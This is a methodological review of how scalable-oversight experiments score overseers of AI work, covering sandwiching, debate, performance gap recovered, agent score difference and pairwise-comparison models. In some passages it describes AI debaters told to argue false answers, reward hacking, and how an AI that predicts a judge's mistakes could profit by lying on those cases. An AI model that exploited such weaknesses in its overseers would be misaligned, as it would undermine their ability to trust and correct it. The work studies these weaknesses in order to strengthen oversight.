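# Scoring AI overseers when the outputs they judge are only partly correct

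## How overseers are scored, and what changes when answers are partly right

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Developers train language models partly on judgements. A person or another model rates an answer, and training pushes the model towards answers that get high ratings. If the judge can't tell good work from bad, training rewards whatever looks good. Researchers have proposed various oversight protocols, which are procedures to help a weaker judge assess stronger work. In debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides in front of the judge. In critique, a model points out flaws. The simplest protocol lets the judge question the model in ordinary conversation.

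Experimenters test a protocol by testing the overseer, the person, model or combination of the two that uses it to judge AI work. The overseer gives a verdict on a piece of that work, called the output, and the experimenter compares the verdict with a reference supplied by someone better informed. In most published experiments the reference is an answer key, and much of the method depends on that choice.

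### Sandwiching

To check an overseer, an experimenter needs someone who knows better than the overseer does, but no such person exists when the system outperforms every human expert. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, avoided this problem with sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than specialists. Non-experts, who understand what the task demands but lack some of the knowledge or skill for it, then try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from the experts or anything they have written. The experts judge the results only at the end. Cotra's example was whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without consulting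 a clinician or a medical text.

The experiment that Bowman and colleagues actually ran was a relaxed version. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key took the place of the live experts. (Some later work puts the expert back: *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) has an expert evaluator in its version of the design.)

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied ten participants, five for each of two multiple-choice tasks. One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes to answer, though reading the story alone would take 15 to 30. They chatted with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, picked one of four options and stated their confidence. Each participant answered 100 questions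 with the assistant and a different 100 without it. The researchers then excluded one person from each group who beat the model unaided and so could hardly represent a non-expert. Without the assistant, these two scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, while the others averaged 57% and 49%.

Accuracy here is the fraction of questions on which a participant's chosen option matches the key, averaged over the four remaining participants. Bowman and colleagues also computed a group verdict by multiplying the probabilities the four people gave each option and taking the option with the highest product. Someone who chose (B) with 60% confidence counted as giving about 13% to each of the other three options, and someone at 25%, a pure guess, had no influence.

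| Accuracy, % | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Participants alone, group verdict | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with the model, group verdict | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, which was the result the experiment was designed to test for. But Bowman and colleagues listed the "relatively unrealistic setting of unambiguous multiple-choice questions" among the limits of their result.

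### Questions with two options

Debate studies went further in the same direction, because two debating models each need a position to defend. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, and every question had exactly two candidate answers. If a question originally had more options, they generally kept the right one and a random wrong one, and if it had none, they created a pair. For school arithmetic problems, they had a model write 32 small programs per problem, then took one that computed the right number and one that computed a wrong one. For a set of logic exercises, they took the correct chain of reasoning and made the false version by swapping "is" and "is not".

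Kenton and colleagues also left out MMLU's business ethics questions because these lack clearly right and wrong answers. This followed Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), who filtered the reading questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* more strictly. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated unambiguous, and they paired each right answer with the most tempting wrong one.

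Some ambiguous questions still got through. Kenton and colleagues read twelve debates in which their strongest judge had picked the wrong side. The debates were on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had found a reading that supported its answer. All six count as judge errors, though it isn't obvious that the judge was at fault.

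Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) still use this format in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known technologies, each with one true and one false statement, and collected 507 decisions from human judges across five experiments. In the main debate experiment, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Each debater had to keep to a general stance that fitted its statement, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. This rule is sensible for a debate experiment, but it also means that the judge can never see an answer between the two statements.

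### What a known label supplies

When each question has one right option and the experimenter knows which, four useful things come free.

The reference answers are beyond dispute, at least after filtering like that done by Khan and colleagues, so readers don't need to ask who graded the answers or whether another expert would have agreed. The chance level is also known to be 50% with two options and 25% with four. The judges in Carro and colleagues' study started out below chance, while the unaided QuALITY participants, at 48.6% with four options, scored nearly double what guessing would give. Every wrong pick counts as one missed question, so nobody has to decide which mistakes are worse.

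The last is the error bar. If an overseer is right on a share *p* of *n* independent questions, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 75 right out of 100, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about 8.5 points either way. Real experiments need a little more care, but the calculation still fits on one line. Kenton and colleagues mostly put each question to the judge twice with the answers in swapped order, so they averaged the two verdicts before computing a 95% interval from the normal distribution.

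When the model writes its own answer, the chance level is no longer fixed, because it depends on how often the model is right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model solve programming problems and grid puzzles while a weaker model judged each solution correct or incorrect. Automatic checks served as the reference, so the labels were as firm as before. In one pairing the stronger model solved 73.7% of the programming problems. At that rate, a judge that called every solution correct would be 73.7% accurate without catching any mistakes. The paper therefore reports macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a class that the judge finds with the share of its calls for that class that are right. The judge that called everything correct would score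 about 0.85 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.42.

Free-form answers can also be right in one respect and wrong in another. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write full solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. They measured accuracy by the final answer alone and acknowledge that a solution that reaches the right number through flawed reasoning counts as fully correct. The judge worked under the same rule, so it couldn't reject a solution just because it found a broken step, and might have to work out for itself whether the final number was right.

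### One answer that is partly right

Suppose someone asks a model for the period of a pendulum of length *L*. The model correctly sets up and solves the equation of motion step by step, but gives the period as π√(*L*/*g*) instead of 2π√(*L*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. It also fails to mention that the formula holds only for small swings.

A grader using only an answer key would mark this output wrong, but would mark it right if the constant were correct and the derivation were nonsense. An expert would want to give partial credit, but experts could differ on how much. A physics teacher might give it 7 out of 10 for the method. An engineer who wants a two-second pendulum, and who would cut it four times too long by following the formula, might give it 2. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates crisp tasks, where success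 is verifiable and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. Pendulum physics is about as crisp as a subject can be, and the teacher and the engineer agree on every fact about this output. They still grade it differently, so the reference grade is open to dispute even here.

There is also no fixed chance level when answers are partly right. If the expert reference grade for the pendulum answer is 6, an overseer who hasn't read the answer can match it by guessing 6. An overseer who gives every answer a 6 is never more than one point off if the expert grades in that batch all lie between 5 and 7, but can be six points off if they run from 0 to 10. The score from guessing has no standard value like 50%, because it depends on how the expert grades are spread and how the experimenter measures closeness.

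Weighting all errors equally also stops making sense when answers are partly right. Suppose one overseer spots the wrong constant but overlooks the missing caveat, and another does the reverse. Each has found one of the two flaws, but the first has saved the engineer from a serious mistake, while the second has added a note that hardly matters for a clock, whose pendulum swings through a small angle anyway. Equal weights were largely a convention even for right-or-wrong verdicts. Elasky and colleagues point out that endorsing a wrong answer teaches the model in training that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

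The binomial formula gives the error bar for right-or-wrong verdicts because the share of right verdicts determines their spread. With grades, the average error doesn't determine the spread, so the spread has to be estimated from the data. For example, one overseer may be two points off on every answer, while another is exact on four answers out of five and ten points off on the fifth. Both have an average error of two points, but the second overseer's average is far less certain. The reference grade is also uncertain, since the teacher might give the same output a different grade next week.

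Researchers can replace the known label in four main ways. An expert can give each output a quality score, and the experimenter checks how close the overseer's score comes to it. With a rubric, the expert marks each criterion separately (equation of motion, constant, range of validity), and a rule combines the marks into a score. With a defect list, the expert lists the flaws in the output and the overseer earns credit for finding them, so the experimenter needs a way to decide when a criticism matches a listed flaw. With pairwise rankings, the expert says only which of two outputs is better, and the overseer has to rank them in the same order.

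### Performance gap recovered

Whatever the score, an experimenter usually wants to know how far a protocol has brought the overseer towards expert level. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced a measure for this, performance gap recovered, or PGR. They trained a strong model on labels from a weak one and compared the result with the weak model itself and with the same strong model trained on true labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes the formula out, and in general terms it reads:

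PGR = (score with the method − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline)

A value of 0 means the method does no better than the weak baseline, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 with a supervisor at GPT-2's level, they typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a term to the training objective that favours confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%.

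For the sandwiching results above, the formula gives (75.4 − 57.2)/(90.0 − 57.2) = 0.55 for individual participants on MMLU and 0.63 on QuALITY. For the group verdicts, each compared with the unaided group, it gives 0.50 and 0.83. So the same experiment can yield quite different fractions depending on the baseline. The 90% ceiling for MMLU is also doubtful, because it is a hypothesised score for a committee of experts, which nobody had measured. With a ceiling of 85%, the first figure would be 0.65.

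PGR is least reliable when the gap between baseline and ceiling is small. In the 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues used ordinary training with an AI judge as the baseline (72.63% peak accuracy) and training on the true answers as the ceiling (77.30%). Debate reached 74.74%, so it recovered 2.11 of the 4.67 points, or 45%. The lower end of their 95% interval for debate is 73.69%, which would reduce the recovered share to 23% if the other two figures stayed the same.

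When answers are graded on a scale, PGR also assumes that equal differences in grade are worth the same, because it divides one difference by another. A step from 4 to 5 therefore counts as much as a step from 8 to 9, which the expert graders may not have intended. Accuracy doesn't require this assumption, because each percentage point is always one more correct answer per hundred questions. Adding the same constant to every grade, or multiplying every grade by one, leaves PGR unchanged, but stretching one end of the scale can change it.

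### Two overseers to compare

A made-up example shows the choice an experimenter faces when using graded references. An expert grades ten answers on a scale from 0 to 10 and gives them 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. Overseer A gives every answer one point too many. Overseer B agrees with the expert on the first seven answers, but gives 9, 8 and 7 to the answers the expert graded 7, 8 and 9.

| Answer | Expert | Overseer A | Overseer B |
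|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 7 |

Someone who wants to publish the best of the ten answers may prefer one of the two overseers, while someone who wants to know how good each answer is may prefer the other. Neither overseer scores higher on all the usual agreement statistics.

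## Scoring the overseer's verdict or the finished work

Overseers A and B both graded ten finished answers that they couldn't change. In practice, an overseer often asks for revisions, corrects mistakes or steers the model before it writes anything. People usually want good work, and an accurate grade is only a means to it. So an experimenter has to choose whether to score the overseer's verdicts, the finished work that the overseer and the AI produce together, or the incentive, meaning the reward that the protocol gives the AI for good and bad behaviour.

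| Design | What stays the same | What the experimenter measures | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The outputs | Agreement between the verdicts and the expert reference | Can the overseer tell good work from bad? |
| Final artifact | The task, the AI model and the time allowed | Expert grade of the finished work | Does the team deliver good work? |
| Incentive | The question, the AI model and the judge | Difference in reward between arguing for a true answer and arguing for a false one | Would training under this protocol favour honesty? |

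### Verdicts on fixed outputs

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's Gemini models had written to users. Skilled raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. Ordinary online workers and an AI fact-checker with a search engine then judged the same sentences. The AI was right on 87.7% of them and the workers' majority vote on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, it was right on only 60.5% and the workers on 71.3%. Sending just those sentences to the workers raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the workers could also see the AI's search results and the evidence it had selected.

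Jain and colleagues kept the sentences fixed and varied what the assistant displayed, so they could attribute differences in accuracy to the display. They found that workers relied on the assistant too much when it also showed its reasoning, label and confidence. If the workers had rewritten the sentences with the assistant's help, each group would have produced different text, and it would have been much harder to isolate the display's effect on their judgement.

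### Steering a document

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, by Enyu Zhou and colleagues, is an artifact experiment. The artifact is a product requirements document, which tells developers what a website has to do. Zhou and colleagues had language models write a requirements document for each of several real websites, to stand for what the user truly wanted. The user knew its contents but opened with only a vague request, for example for a recipe-sharing platform. Under the protocol, the model breaks the job into a tree of small decisions and has the user choose or rank options for each. Users can also say they don't care or don't know. The model uses the answers in later questions and writes its own requirements document at the end.

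Most of the weak supervisors were simulated. In the main 37-case experiment, the language model DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert. On 272 test exchanges, human annotators agreed with each other 72.2% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with them 67.7% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also hired one human non-expert, who worked through ten cases.

The expert evaluator was also a language model. One model split each intent document into separate requirements, and another, Qwen3-235B, checked which of them the new document met. The alignment score is the fraction met. To validate this method, Zhou and colleagues compared three language models as evaluators on 80 tasks and found pairwise agreement of 0.87 to 0.90, though an expert might still disagree with all three. Human annotators did check the requirements and called only 0.5% of them unreasonable.

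| Alignment score | No interaction | Plain conversation | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The decision tree did best with all three models, but by very different margins. The headline gain of 54% is for Gemini compared with plain conversation. Compared with no interaction, the gain is 19% for Gemini and about two points for Claude. Plain conversation did worse than no interaction with two of the three models.

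The overall scores also fit poorly with the scores for the document's five parts. With GPT-5, the decision tree beat plain conversation by 0.08 to 0.13 in each part, but by 0.17 overall. Averaging the five parts equally gives a gain of 0.10 instead of 0.17 for GPT-5, and a relative gain of 31% instead of 54% for Gemini.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish the difficulty of saying what one wants from the difficulty of checking the result, and their protocol addresses the first. The users supplied information the model could not have obtained otherwise. They didn't have to notice the model's mistakes, so a high alignment score is weak evidence that they could have.

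### Good work from a poor overseer

An artifact score gives the team credit for everything the AI would have got right alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a medical trial by Goh and colleagues in which fifty physicians worked through complex cases and blinded experts scored their reasoning against a rubric. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%, which shows that the physicians failed to make use of it. Without that figure, the model would have seemed to offer little help. If the physicians had simply copied its answers, they would have scored 92% and the human-AI team would have looked very successful, although the physicians had contributed nothing.

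Deference like this works only when the AI is good. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggestions from language models helped less-experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but that biased suggestions cut the gains sharply. An overseer can also get good work from an AI without understanding it well. According to *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), Balepur and colleagues found that people completed a first programming task better with coding agents but understood the code less. They lost most of this advantage when they had to extend the code without the agent.

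The same problem affects question-answering experiments, where a participant's final answer is both the finished work and a verdict on what the model said. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reexamined the transcripts of Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment to find out why people working with the model had done so well. In the conference version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report that on MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others.

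We can roughly estimate what this strategy would score. Suppose participants know a fraction *k* of the answers and guess among four options on the rest. They scored 57.2% alone on MMLU, which implies a *k* of about 0.43. If they instead defer on the rest to a model that is right 65.6% of the time, they should score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.656, or about 80%. The real participants scored 75.4%. The estimate is generous, because it assumes the model is as accurate on the questions people don't know as it is overall. Still, people could plausibly have reached 75.4% without checking any of the model's claims.

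The advantage over a model with accuracy *m* is *k*(1 − *m*). That is 15 points for the model in the experiment and would be 2 points for a model that is right 95% of the time, so the advantage shrinks as models become more accurate, which is also when oversight becomes harder.

The transcripts are only indirect evidence for this, since hard questions also lead to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues also found no such pattern in the reading task, QuALITY, where participants hadn't had time to read the story and so had little knowledge of their own to use. The gains there probably had a different cause.

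### Two tests of deference

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies of their own, using two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban (a constructed language) that few participants could answer unaided.

In the first study, 192 online workers answered four questions each, chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again. GPT-3.5's direct answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have got by copying those direct answers. The half who had first read arguments for both options scored 73%, against 69% for the others. The arguments had no significant benefit in the planned analysis, but in an exploratory analysis they helped when the model was wrong.

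Accuracy split by whether the model was right is more informative about oversight than overall accuracy. Each participant faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants got that question right. Anyone who always deferred to the model's direct answer would have got it wrong. But not all 72 had caught an error, because in 20 of these conversations the model had argued for the right answer. In 40, participants had drawn out contradictions, worked out the answer by probing the model in different ways, or both.

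The second study gave people more time and better pay. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. One group also got a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. That group averaged 73% and the other 74%, which was not a significant difference. Copying GPT-4 every time would have scored 75%.

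In both groups, research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Some said this was because they had found nothing to contradict it. The list may not have helped much, as experts judged only 39% of its items likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also had ten people do the task without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73% too, but their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 points against 4 in the group that saw only GPT-4's answer. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few to support firm conclusions, but the averages alone would not have shown that this group did its own research while the other probably relied on GPT-4.

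### Good verdicts that improve nothing

An overseer can also judge the work correctly and still be unable to improve it. Suppose the expert and the overseer both give 4 out of 10 to the pendulum answer with the wrong constant. The overseer has detected that something is wrong but can't identify it, so it can only tell the model that the answer needs more care. The model rewrites the introduction and adds a worked example with the same wrong constant, and the expert gives the new version a 4 as well.

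If an overseer grades a draft accurately but doesn't identify its flaws, it would do well in a study that scores its verdict but show no benefit in one that scores the finished work. Both results would be correct. The grade is useful for choosing among several drafts or as a reward in training. It is little use to someone who has one draft and needs to fix it, which is one reason to pair people with critic models that point to specific flaws.

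An experimenter can find out where the process fails by giving the overseer's comments to an expert, who revises the draft using only those comments. If the draft improves, the comments were good enough and the AI being overseen failed to act on them. Otherwise, the overseer hadn't identified the problem.

### From draft to final

Keeping the AI's first draft lets the experimenter separate what the team did from what the AI had already done. For example, two teams might each deliver a report that meets 8 of 10 requirements, but Team P's AI draft met only 5 of them, while Team Q's already met 8.

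| | Draft | Repaired | Damaged | Final | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team P | 5 | 4 | 1 | 8 | +3 |
| Team Q | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

The final scores are equal, but Team P added three points and Team Q added none. The change in score doesn't show that Team Q made one repair and one new mistake, which isn't the same as leaving the draft alone. Team Q also had less to fix, repairing one of two failures while Team P repaired four of five. A draft that met all ten requirements could only have got worse, so an overseer who sensibly left it untouched would score zero. The fairest comparison gives both teams the same drafts, including some good ones, and counts repairs and damage separately.

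Some of the change may also come from the AI. If Team P's model would have raised its own draft from 5 to 7 when asked to look it over, the overseer was responsible for one point of the three. The change also includes the error in both grades. If these errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 point, their difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. If the experimenter selects the drafts with the lowest grades, some will seem to improve only because the grader was too harsh the first time.

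Zhou and colleagues similarly had GPT-5 write interim documents as the user worked through the decision tree. The alignment score rose as the user gave more answers, both for the simulated users and for the hired non-expert. A control run with random answers would have shown how much of that rise was due to the user.

### What the AI stands to gain

Verdict and artifact scores both take the AI's behaviour as given, but training on an overseer's verdicts changes it. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that experimenters should therefore measure the reward itself. They have an AI argue for the true answer to a question and, in a separate run, for the false one. Their agent score difference, or ASD, is

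ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

where *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the AI has argued for that. These come from different runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. A positive value means that honesty pays. In practice, Sudhir and colleagues use a version based on the Brier score (a squared-error measure for probabilities), which avoids infinite values. Their formula for it simplifies to 2(*p*(true) − *p*(false)), so it runs from −2 to 2 and gives 0.4 in this example.

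The OpenTrust protocol, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it, shows how the ASD differs from accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so a judge who always believed it would be over 90% accurate. But that judge would also have believed every false answer, so both probabilities are 1 and the ASD is 0.

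In a demonstration, Sudhir and colleagues used 100 of these mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as the agents. In the Brier version, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the number of turns and whether the debaters spoke at the same time. The judge scored 1.24 when it answered without input from any agent, and 1.23 when it read a single one-sided argument. Consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37, so letting this judge ask questions seems to have made it easier to mislead. The experiment is small, with one weak judge and one type of problem, and debate's lead over no input is modest.

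A larger worry is that the agents lied because the experimenters told them to. The result carries over to training only if a model that has learnt to deceive would argue much as these agents did. An average can also hide the cases that matter most. A protocol with an ASD of 1.5 on 95 questions and −1 on the other five averages 1.375, about the same as debate, but an AI that could recognise those five would do best to lie on them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the related point that evaluators may still reward honesty if their mistakes are just noise, but an AI that learns to predict those mistakes may gain from dishonesty. Two equally accurate overseers can therefore create quite different incentives. Sudhir and colleagues propose looking at worst-case ASD in future work.

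They also note that the framework could use quality ratings instead of true and false labels. For the pendulum, an experimenter could have the model write one version with the correct constant and one with the wrong one, each as convincing as possible, and compare the overseer's grades. If the correct version gets 8 and the wrong one 7, the model gains a point by being right. If both get 8, it gains nothing, even if those grades are close to the expert's on average.

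### Baselines for each design

| Design | AI alone | Overseer alone | Expert-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The AI's own verdicts, and the result of accepting every output | Verdicts without the protocol | A second expert's verdicts on the same outputs |
| Final artifact | The AI's work after the same number of revisions | The overseer's own attempt at the task | Work by the same AI with an expert steering it |
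| Incentive | A judge who believes whatever the AI argues | A judge who never hears from the AI | A judge who knows the answer |

When an experiment scores the finished work, the AI-alone baseline is the most important one to include, because without it nobody can tell a good overseer from a good AI. Recchia and colleagues recommend a related baseline called open consultancy, in which the AI chooses an answer and argues for it to the judge. In 2025 they knew of no published test in which a protocol had beaten this baseline with human judges and a frontier model. In incentive designs, a judge who believes everything scores 0 by definition, and a judge who knows the answer scores 2 in the Brier version, so experimenters only need to measure the overseer-alone baseline.

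Expert-supervised runs are expensive, but the performance gap recovered can't be calculated without one, because the expert's score is the ceiling. Zhou and colleagues describe the effect of an oversight method as the gap between non-expert and expert supervision, but they didn't have an expert steer the model. With GPT-5, their decision tree raised the alignment score from 0.481 without interaction to 0.670. The non-experts recovered 70% of the gap if an expert answering the same questions would have reached 0.75, but only 40% if the expert would have reached 0.95.

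## Expert ratings or pairwise comparisons as the reference

Whether an experimenter scores verdicts or finished work, an expert has to judge how good some outputs are. The expert can give each output a number, or read two outputs together and say which is better. Numerical ratings also put the outputs in order, but that order often disagrees with direct comparisons of the same outputs. Each method also leaves out information that an oversight experiment may need.

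### How experts rate

To collect ratings, the experimenter fixes a scale, describes what its points mean and shows each expert one output at a time. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked online workers to rate a small language model's answers from 1 to 7, taking accuracy, coherence and harmlessness into account. Four people rated each answer. When the researchers used the rounded average of three ratings as the reference, the fourth differed from it by 1.08 points on average. About 80% of the ratings were 5, 6 or 7, so an error of one point could easily reverse the order of two answers.

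### How experts compare

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used comparisons to test AI models on professional work from 44 occupations. For each of 220 tasks, experts in the occupation received the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of which was by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average to grade. The main result for each model was its win rate, the share of comparisons in which experts preferred its work to the professional's.

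A win rate is enough when every output faces the same opponent. If the outputs face each other in various pairings, the experimenter has to turn the results into a single scale, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. The model gives each output *i* a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that an expert will prefer *i* to *j* with probability

P(*i* beats *j*) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^(xⱼ − xᵢ))

where xᵢ is the natural logarithm of πᵢ. An output with twice the strength of another should win two comparisons out of three. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, describe the usual way to fit such models, which is to find the strengths that make the experts' actual choices most probable. For Bradley-Terry, this leads to a condition that is easy to check by hand: each output's expected number of wins must equal the number it actually got.

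Suppose fifteen physics teachers compare three answers to the pendulum question, X, Y and Z. They prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and X to Z, each by 11 votes to 4. Fitting the model starts with every strength at 1. Each step then divides each answer's total wins by the sum, over its opponents, of 15/(own strength + opponent's strength). The first step gives 22/(7.5 + 7.5) = 1.47 for X, 1 for Y and 0.53 for Z. Repeating the step with the new values moves the strengths toward the ratio 4 : 2 : 1.

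| Answer | Wins out of 30 | Strength | Logarithm of strength | Elo score, with Z set at 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 22 | 4 | 1.39 | 1241 |
| Y | 15 | 2 | 0.69 | 1120 |
| Z | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1000 |

With these strengths, X should win 15 × 4/6 = 10 votes against Y and 15 × 4/5 = 12 against Z. The total of 22 matches X's actual total, as it should, but the individual pairs don't fit exactly because X got 11 votes in each. The model assumes that if one answer beats a second two to one, and the second beats a third two to one, the first will beat the third four to one.

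Elo scores, used in chess and on chatbot leaderboards, express the same model's strengths on a different scale. The natural logarithm of the strength is multiplied by 400/ln 10, or about 174, so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Chess federations update the scores after each game because players improve, but a finished report doesn't change between comparisons, so an experimenter can fit all the votes at once.

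A single scale can't represent preferences that go round in a circle. If X beat Y, Y beat Z and Z beat X, all by 11 to 4, the three would have equal wins and the model would give them equal strengths, just as if nobody had a preference. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how consistent language-model judges' preferences were in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. In 7.6% of samples, Llama 3 70B preferred one response to a second and the second to a third, but not the first to the third. The 8B version did this in 10.8% of samples.

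### Ties

The basic model cannot represent an expert who thinks two outputs are equally good. The simplest remedy is to count a tie as half a win for each output. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) still does this, alongside a model with explicit ties. But ten experts who all call a pair equal then give the same 5–5 result as ten who split evenly, even though no overseer could match all ten when they split.

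Two older models give ties their own probability. Both assign each output *i* a positive strength πᵢ. Rao and Kupper (1967) assume that experts can't separate two outputs when the difference they perceive in log strength is below a threshold. If ν is e raised to that threshold, output *i* beats output *j* with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + νπⱼ), and the probability of a tie is one minus the two win probabilities. Davidson (1970) makes the probabilities of a win for *i*, a win for *j* and a tie proportional to πᵢ, πⱼ and ν√(πᵢπⱼ), where ν is now a parameter that sets how common ties are.

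If X and Y have strengths 4 and 2, Rao and Kupper's model with ν = 2 gives X a 50% chance of winning, Y 20% and a tie 30%. Davidson's model with ν = 1 gives 45%, 23% and 32%. Excluding ties, Davidson's model keeps the odds of X beating Y at two to one, the ratio of their strengths, while Rao and Kupper's raises them to 2.5 to one. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) attributes this difference to Davidson's starting rule that the odds between two options should depend only on their strengths.

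Both models use one ν for all pairs, which may be too simple. Ameli and colleagues fitted them to votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, and found errors of more than 10% on ties. When they let ν vary between pairs, the errors fell by a factor of about 100.

Experts may also favour whichever output they read first. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes a correction from 1977 that multiplies the strength of the output shown first by a constant. To estimate that constant, the experimenter has to vary the order in which the outputs are shown.

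### What comparisons leave out

Adding the same number to every logarithm in the table doesn't change the predicted votes. So if X, Y and Z all had the wrong constant in the formula, the teachers could still vote exactly as before. The strengths would still be 4, 2 and 1, and X would rank first even though nobody should use any of the three answers.

A win rate counts all losses equally, even though the losing work can differ widely in quality. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took work by GPT-5 that had lost to the professional's and asked other experts to rate how bad it was. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", for work that might, for example, give a wrong diagnosis, and about 26% were "bad", meaning unfit for use. About half called the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and 23% called it better.

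Comparisons also measure how reliably experts can tell two outputs apart, rather than how much better one is. If two reports are identical except for a typo on page 9, every expert may prefer the clean copy, which would make the Bradley-Terry estimate of the gap infinite.

When two outputs are close in quality, their style may decide the winner. Tripathi and colleagues tested this with four open-weight language models as judges. They recorded which of two responses a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing response to be more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing its content. The judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when comparing the pair, but in 9% when scoring each response separately.

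In a second test, both responses followed every formatting instruction. When scoring them separately, the judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but they called them equal in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Separate scoring still picked out responses that broke an instruction, even when an assertive tone had been added to them, so the scale was not too coarse to register any difference. Accuracy in direct comparisons fell sharply when that tone was added.

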